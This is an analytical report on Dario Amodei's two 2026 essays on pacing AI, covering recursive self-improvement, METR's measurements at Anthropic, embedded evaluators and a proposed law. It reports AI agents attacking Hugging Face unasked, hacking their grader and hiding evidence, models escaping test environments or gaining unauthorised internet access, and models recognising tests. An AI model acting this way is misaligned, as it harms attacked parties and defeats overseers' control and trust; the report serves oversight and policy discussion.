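# How Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" extends his September 2026 call to slow AI

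## The two essays and what each proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei argues that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing. Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and one of a handful competing to build the most capable AI. He moved from biology into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, before Anthropic launched in 2021. He published both essays on his personal website, the first on 12 September 2026 and the second on 30 November.

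In the September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for alarm: AI's growing part in building AI, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. He then sets out a three-step plan, explains what the extra time would be good for, and discusses each step in turn. The November essay opens with Anthropic's strategy as Amodei sees it. Most of the rest outlines a federal law in five principles, then lists similar measures that Anthropic has already taken, or is starting to take, without a law requiring them.

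An idea that Amodei calls the Race to the Top connects the law to the list. In his experience, when recruits and customers visibly choose a company because it adopted a responsible practice, its competitors become interested in the practice too. So Anthropic's voluntary steps also serve to promote the law.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It passes through roughly four stages, and the measures in the two essays apply at different stages.

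Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of data, much of it text and code. This produces the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft is a concern from this point on, even before anyone uses the model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour attempts that score well. Developers also do much of their alignment work at this stage, trying to make the model behave as people intend.

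The company then deploys the model internally, and employees use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. It releases the model to customers last, sometimes much later.

Anthropic's earlier calls for mandatory risk assessment concerned commercially released models and left out every stage before release. That looks like a serious gap, because restrictions on release would not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026. Johnson (2026) recounted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from several companies escaped internal testing environments in those months and in some cases broke into real-world systems.

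The stages also help distinguish Anthropic's own measures. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, and has held up general releases until its misuse classifiers improve. (These classifiers detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as a cyberattack.) Johnson's report conflates some of these measures, presenting the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model rather than to the training of the next one.

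### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then help build the next ones. It comes in degrees. People may design every experiment and let a model write the code, or models may do most of the work while people supervise. In full RSI, models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

Writers use the shorter term loosely, which causes some confusion about whether RSI has arrived. In September, Amodei wrote that RSI was starting to happen across the industry. In a 2 December newsletter post in *AI*, Michael Parekh (2026) reserved the name for the last stage, with no human in the loop, and placed the industry one stage short of it. Scientific American quoted an earlier Anthropic statement on RSI: "We are not there yet". These statements mostly don't contradict each other, because they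 differ over how much of the work AI must do before the name applies.

In November, Amodei held that models could not yet do full RSI but could become "capable of it in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and provided some evidence on how near. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz added that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

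"Naive" is accurate because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and a doubling of speed while people still choose and judge the experiments does not show when they will no longer be needed. The evidence still makes Amodei's "near future" hard to dismiss, and the proposals that follow take that timing as a premise.

### September: three steps

The plan in the September essay goes as follows.

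1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, METR for example, ongoing access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some kinds of agreement between competitors difficult.
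3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and face up to the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. But they do get harder. Anthropic could bring in evaluators on its own authority, and committed to doing so the same day. Limits on pace need its competitors to agree, and the global step needs rival states to agree. The steps also depend on one another. Without evaluators inside a company, nobody can tell whether it has kept a promise to slow down, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

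Louis Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a French translation with commentary, observed that no AI laboratory had committed to unilateral measures of this kind before, and that the measures were modest. Both observations seem fair. The September essay made one firm promise, about access. It was much less definite about what a limit on the rate of progress would consist of, and so was other writing on the subject. In mid-November the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that pacing had become popular although "no one knows what that means" in operational terms.

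### November: five principles

Twelve days after Leicht's complaint, Amodei offered what he called an early outline of legislation. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table lists each principle, the stage at which it takes effect, and its closest counterpart in the September plan.

| Principle | What the law would require | Where it takes hold | September counterpart |
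|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | The company assesses the risks of each new frontier model and discloses serious incidents | Start of training; start of internal deployment | Common safety standards (step two), loosely |
| 2. Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models and can block them | Internal training; release | Common safety standards (step two), loosely |
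| 3. Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside the company with employee-like access | Every stage | Embedded evaluators (step one) |
| 4. Speed limit on RSI | A significantly more capable model waits before it may help to build its successor | Internal deployment | Limits on pace (step two) |
| 5. Pacing the frontier | A model past a capability threshold needs matching gains in safety and security | Training; deployment | Limits on pace (step two) |

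The proposal for embedded evaluators changes the least between the two essays. Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators and had begun doing so by November. "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposes requiring every frontier company to do the same.

The limits on pace now take two forms, a waiting period and a capability threshold. A waiting period holds back every qualifying model for a set time, however good its safeguards are. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model must meet added safety and security requirements, so a company might lose no time if its safeguards are ready, or wait indefinitely if they are poor. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to slowing AI by capping the computing power that goes into AI research, but was more "enthusiastic" about tying progress to safeguards because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. That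 reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the approach depends heavily on whoever decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

The proposals for risk assessment and testing are less directly tied to the September essay. They can be read as the "common safety standards" of step two written out as duties, but Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already called for much of this, including testing, regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The November version applies earlier, from the start of a model's training and of its internal use.

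Part 2 also replaces coordination among companies with a statute, and this change may matter more than any single principle. The coordination proposed in September runs into antitrust law, though ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) mentions waivers from the US government as one way around it. A statute that binds each frontier company separately requires no agreement between them, but Congress would have to pass it.

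The five principles do not include global coordination, because an American law cannot bind a foreign government. On their own, they would slow only the companies that American law can reach. Amodei still supports global coordination in the November essay, where he restates the step as coordination with China on safety, together with firm export controls. He also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

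### No halt

AI development would continue under both proposals. In September, Amodei defined pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

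The distinction between pacing and pausing is not entirely clean. Under principle five, the authorities could keep one company from training one model until its safeguards caught up, which would be a pause for that company. Amodei seems to reject a general stop, which a single developer could not lift through good safety work. Leicht similarly describes a pause as halting progress and resuming it later, perhaps from a worse position, and pacing as choosing a speed and changing it as security and institutions allow.

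In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that this misses the danger altogether. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not save a driver who cannot see the edge, so he thinks the only sensible thing is to stop. The comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing by going slower. Amodei thinks slower AI development would help researchers understand the risk, because current models give them so much to study, and that a year or two of such study could greatly reduce it.

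This rests on Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Someone who doubts it will find all five principles too weak, however well Congress drafts them.

### January to November 2026

At the start of the year, Amodei had ruled out slowing down as well as stopping. Puel summarises his view in January as being that AI was an existential risk, but that if the democracies slowed, the autocracies would carry on without restraint. In November he still makes this argument, but only against an indefinite stop. One reason for the change is that he now counts on an American lead long enough to allow some delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his estimate that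 American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

- **26 January:** Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay of some 20,000 words on the risks of powerful AI.
- **June:** Anthropic files a draft for a stock market listing and, as Isidore (2026), in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, reports, warns the industry about full RSI. Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
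- **July:** OpenAI discloses that its AI system hacked into another company. Employees of frontier AI companies sign a public statement whose title Amodei later borrows; akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counts 1,134 signatories on 28 July.
- **12 September:** The September essay appears. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voice support the same day.
- **Later in September:** OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after an internal model gains unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
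- **October:** Anthropic agrees to an independent assessment by METR.
- **Early November:** METR publishes its findings on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.
- **19 November:** Anthropic makes its stock market debut, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion.
- **30 November:** The November essay appears. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publish an essay of their own later that day, in which they propose limits on how capable superintelligent systems may become.

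## The reasons given for slowing AI

In the September essay, Amodei writes that AI's acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that progress itself had to slow. His grounds differ from those of the Anthropic employees who, as Puel notes, had warned that week that AI's present course could lead to human extinction. They also differ from those of an AI engineer whose appeal to slow the development of models had run three days before the essay in the magazine that published Puel's translation.

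### The September argument

Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes most of it to AI's growing ability to build its successors. He fears that this, if unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Safety researchers need time to test a model, find its faults and trace their causes. If a company trains its next model before they finish, they are studying a model the company has already replaced.

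This fear depends on the assumption that AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If it sped up both equally, researchers would get as much safety work done for each step in capability as they did before. The assumption is unproven but plausible, because a computer can score most capabilities benchmarks automatically, and nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model can be trusted.

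In the July incident, a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Amodei says the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success and the swarm trying to hack the "grader" that was scoring its performance. Puel adds that the agents hid evidence of what they had done. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

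Amodei thinks the small damage is misleading because it reflects the agents' limited ability, which is growing quickly. A more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep rising if models grow more powerful without better guardrails.

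Amodei attaches no probability to this forecast, and it depends on more than capability. Misalignment would have to stay about as bad as it was in July, although every frontier company now has an obvious reason to work on it. Defenders would also have to fail despite having capable models of their own. Amodei partly addresses the first condition by saying that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He therefore does not regard July as one company's lapse, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the July incident had happened to it. The forecast is reasonable as a warning but much weaker as a prediction with a date.

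Amodei wants to slow AI to gain "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. If the botnet-building swarm marks the critical level, this would require a large slowdown. Stretching 6 to 12 months into 18 to 36 means cutting the pace of progress to between a half and a fifth of what it would otherwise be. He may well have a higher level in mind, in which case a gentler slowdown would be enough. He also argues that if companies coordinate, they can gain this time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, and that the public would have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI.

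### Why not in 2023, or in January?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, had already published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had almost nothing to study. He compares studying those faults at the time to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do show such faults.

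This argument is convincing about laboratory research. But it leaves an uncomfortably narrow window, because models have to become dangerous enough for researchers to learn from them, and developers then have to slow down before the models become too dangerous to contain. A supporter of the 2023 letter could also reply that a pause would have given time for more than alignment experiments. Congress could have written a law, companies could have worked out how to host outside evaluators, and governments could have started talking about verification, all without a capable model. These steps are all on Amodei's list now, when by his own account there is much less time.

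Amodei's position in January 2026 is harder to reconcile with his September call. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". He warned that regulation often backfires, and he criticised people who had called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. He wrote that the most constructive course was to advocate limited rules while finding out whether there was evidence for stronger ones. He saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but for that he wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about it to write rules that might work.

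The two concerns in the September essay fit that test fairly well. The incident made the danger concrete, and the acceleration made it look imminent. Amodei therefore more or less kept to what he had said about the evidence that would justify stronger action. But he reversed his position on whether slowing down was feasible. In January he had ruled it out because autocracies would carry on regardless, an objection that more evidence of danger would not resolve.

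Amodei already expected rapid progress in January, when he thought "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks. By September he believed he could see progress accelerating.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Outsiders can check this claim better than they can check the botnet forecast, and METR began doing so a month before the September essay appeared. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed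 about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR asked how much faster the score had risen since October 2025 than before. Figures from Lorica and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) show that the answer depends on the method.

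| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI, main method | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across variations in method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times |

The figure of 1.4 deserves more attention because METR warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been comparatively slow, which would make any later rise look larger. If so, part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR also warned that the company may have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks, and that progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

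The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models are inconsistent with that interpretation, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly by other people's surprise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

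METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it was much less sure how much AI contributed. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Amodei's September account therefore had the cause roughly right but dated the start somewhat late, since the index had already been rising faster for most of a year.

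The published case is also weaker than the one METR saw. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, but it also coincides with the company's commercial interest. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the case on METR's word. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

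### From faster models to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks a doubling is much more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI helps with only some of the inputs to progress, so its effect on those inputs must be larger than its effect on the total.

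In Cotra's model, capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If efficiency grows at rate *a* and compute at rate *c*, capability grows at *a* + *c*. To double that while compute grows as before, efficiency must grow at 2*a* + *c*, which is more than twice its old rate. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but she works with 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

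Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods rises with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need ever more help to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of perhaps tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. She means something more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than giving each one nine new colleagues.

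Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for her own result. The match adds little support because the staff figure comes from quick polls on the company's internal chat, which METR gave limited weight. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found the company's staff survey to be poor evidence, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Cotra's result is also sensitive to the speed-up she starts with. Starting with 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give roughly a threefold uplift before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which would still be a remarkable change in how research gets done but a much less alarming one.

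METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training AI models, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon be able to.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR published, Anthropic went further than METR. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards according to what its models can do, contains a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce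 even greater acceleration if it continues.

In an amendment to its share prospectus on 2 November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold and admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met in another amendment, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

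A forecast can reasonably count here, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, and a company that waits for the scores will always act late. But Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions from METR's assessment include forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic also has mixed reasons for making the claim, because it is about to sell shares and is both warning investors of a risk and telling them that its research is speeding up. On the evidence METR could publish, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a separate review, METR considered it plausible that the company had done so by July.

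### The rest of the industry

Amodei's September claim was about the whole industry, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds the result consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. But a company's own statements are weaker evidence than an outsider's examination of its data, so METR's findings support Amodei's claim for Anthropic without settling whether it holds for his competitors.

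Outsiders could compare companies only if all of them published the same measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure may be the most useful for judging Amodei's argument, because he fears that control will fall behind capability, and an index of capability covers only one of the two.

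### Choices, and the race to the top

Although the new evidence made things look worse, Amodei opens the November essay by writing mostly about responsibility. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it, and with the right choices "we can make them very small". Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installed and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something seems wrong.

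Amodei wanted the extra time mainly for research in September, but by November he also wanted it for carefulness. A law can require companies to follow careful practices.

Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems, but he doubts that care would be enough for much more capable systems. Amodei's examples do not settle this, because they show that bad choices raise the risk but not how far good ones can lower it.

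If choices matter this much, it also matters who builds AI, which is why Amodei wants a Race to the Top. In this race, a company uses responsible practices to attract recruits and customers, publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and shows that these practices are compatible with commercial success. He says he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. To make recruits' choices more influential, he asks those who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and writes that this works almost every time.

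The story is believable, but it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good, but he sees a way it could go wrong. Candidates who want to look like a good fit for Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits.

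Amodei himself raises a larger problem. The race works better for the leading company, which is better able to get the others to follow, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, with many mistakes, and has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He thinks this record validates the strategy.

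Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one to the top in safety, and that it draws other companies into both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the best safety practices are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. If so, competitors copy an inadequate standard while everyone moves faster. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. A company in second place could then get much of the benefit while doing less to speed up the field.

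This seems to be the strongest criticism of the November essay's opening, and METR's findings strengthen it. The best evidence for the acceleration that alarms Amodei comes from inside his own company. To defend leading, he would need to show that the extra influence Anthropic gains by being first outweighs the extra speed it causes. His appeal to the company's record does not show this, because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved if Anthropic had been a step behind.

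Anthropic's prospectus makes it even harder to believe that the company would gladly give up the lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading published in late October, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. He also reads the filing to mean that the company would bring in evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. That second conclusion was soon out of date, because a month later Anthropic announced a delay to its own pretraining. The first still holds, so Amodei is warning against the full form of a process whose earlier stages his company is counting on.

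Other critics note that Anthropic earlier lobbied to limit the government's powers to intervene in AI and opposed some stricter safety rules, according to *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report. A spokesperson answered that the company's position on regulating AI before harm occurs had changed in recent years. That is consistent with the move from January's limited rules to November's proposed law, but it also means that Anthropic caused some of the delay in getting such a law.

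## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Anthropic promised in September to embed outside evaluators, and by mid-October a team of six from METR had equipment and workspace at the company. This is the oldest of Anthropic's pacing measures, so it already has some track record.

Outside organisations were already testing frontier models, but they often saw only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before its release. Much of the risk also lies in a company's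 procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs and what staff do when they see something worrying. Evaluators can't learn this by questioning a model. Some models can also recognise a test, which makes good behaviour in one weaker evidence than it seems. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about procedures doesn't depend on who makes it.

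In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes the evaluators' job as observing models during training, following decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talking directly to employees. Working inside the company also helps evaluators notice blind spots. When Amodei outlined this step in September, he wanted evaluators to report incidents but did not specify to whom. Anthropic has since mentioned reporting to the public. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators also be free to report directly to a company's board.

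### Checking a promise to slow down

Amodei claims that other promises about pace depend on this step. Suppose a company promises to start training its next model six weeks late. Outsiders see only the release, months afterwards, and release dates slip for many reasons, so a late release wouldn't show that the company had kept its promise. An evaluator who can read the records of the company's computing clusters can see when training began. Similar records would show whether employees had used a new model for research during a waiting period, and an evaluator working in the building might also hear about it from employees.

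Dates are easier to check than whether companies took adequate time to make their models safe, as Amodei wants, because no log shows whether the time was adequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because she thinks what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to confirm or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game it.

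Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Companies would benefit too, because they find it hard to share details privately with competitors and mostly learn about each other's methods from published work.

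By contrast, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The two approaches are more similar than they look, since a company that expects someone to test its claims has to state them precisely enough to be proven false. But Cotra seems right about the order for loss of control, where precise claims mostly don't exist yet. Amodei's argument works as he presents it for a promise to wait six weeks, which is already precise.

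### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and other agencies assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners read internal documents and meet managers so that they notice trouble before it appears in the accounts. The comparison illustrates well how embedded evaluators would spend their days.

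The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker on power. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, choose them or send them home, and their agency can fine it or order it to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Four days after the September essay, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also wrote that the proposal was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the November essay, in which Amodei asks for a law that would bind his own company, but the objection about authority is correct.

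The comparison favours METR in one respect, because it publishes findings, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential. Publication is also METR's only real means of putting pressure on a company, so the terms on which it may publish matter more than almost anything else in the arrangement.

### Anthropic's evaluators and their terms

On 18 September, six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators will attack models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should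 report it.

METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff have almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum asks for, which is the access given to senior employees who do comparable work.

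Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations. One of them is Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

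METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings because, it says, some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore wants evaluators to see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions, with whatever evidence they can share.

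### METR's review of the August risk report

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review done without the new access, which makes it a useful baseline. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report for August 2026, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic still had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

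They were assessing Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. If that turned out to be wrong, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

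Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned, but thought they were probably too weak for this to lead to catastrophe yet.

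This reassurance depends on the weakness of the models reviewed, so it lasts only until a stronger model arrives. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. The review therefore provides little reassurance about the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January.

It also shows what an outsider with inside information can add. The internal risk report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell this to people who had read only the public version, but they have to take its word for how much less to trust the monitoring.

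### More access, more redaction

METR had far more access for two pieces of work it published on 5 November. One assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
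|---|---|---|---|
| Review on misalignment, 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review on automated research, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

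The pattern rests on only three cases, but it is what one would expect. A reviewer who has seen unreleased models and training plans has many more secrets to give away than one who has read a single report. Deeper access can therefore improve METR's conclusions while leaving the public less able to check them. METR's right to say where its findings depend on redacted material only partly solves this problem.

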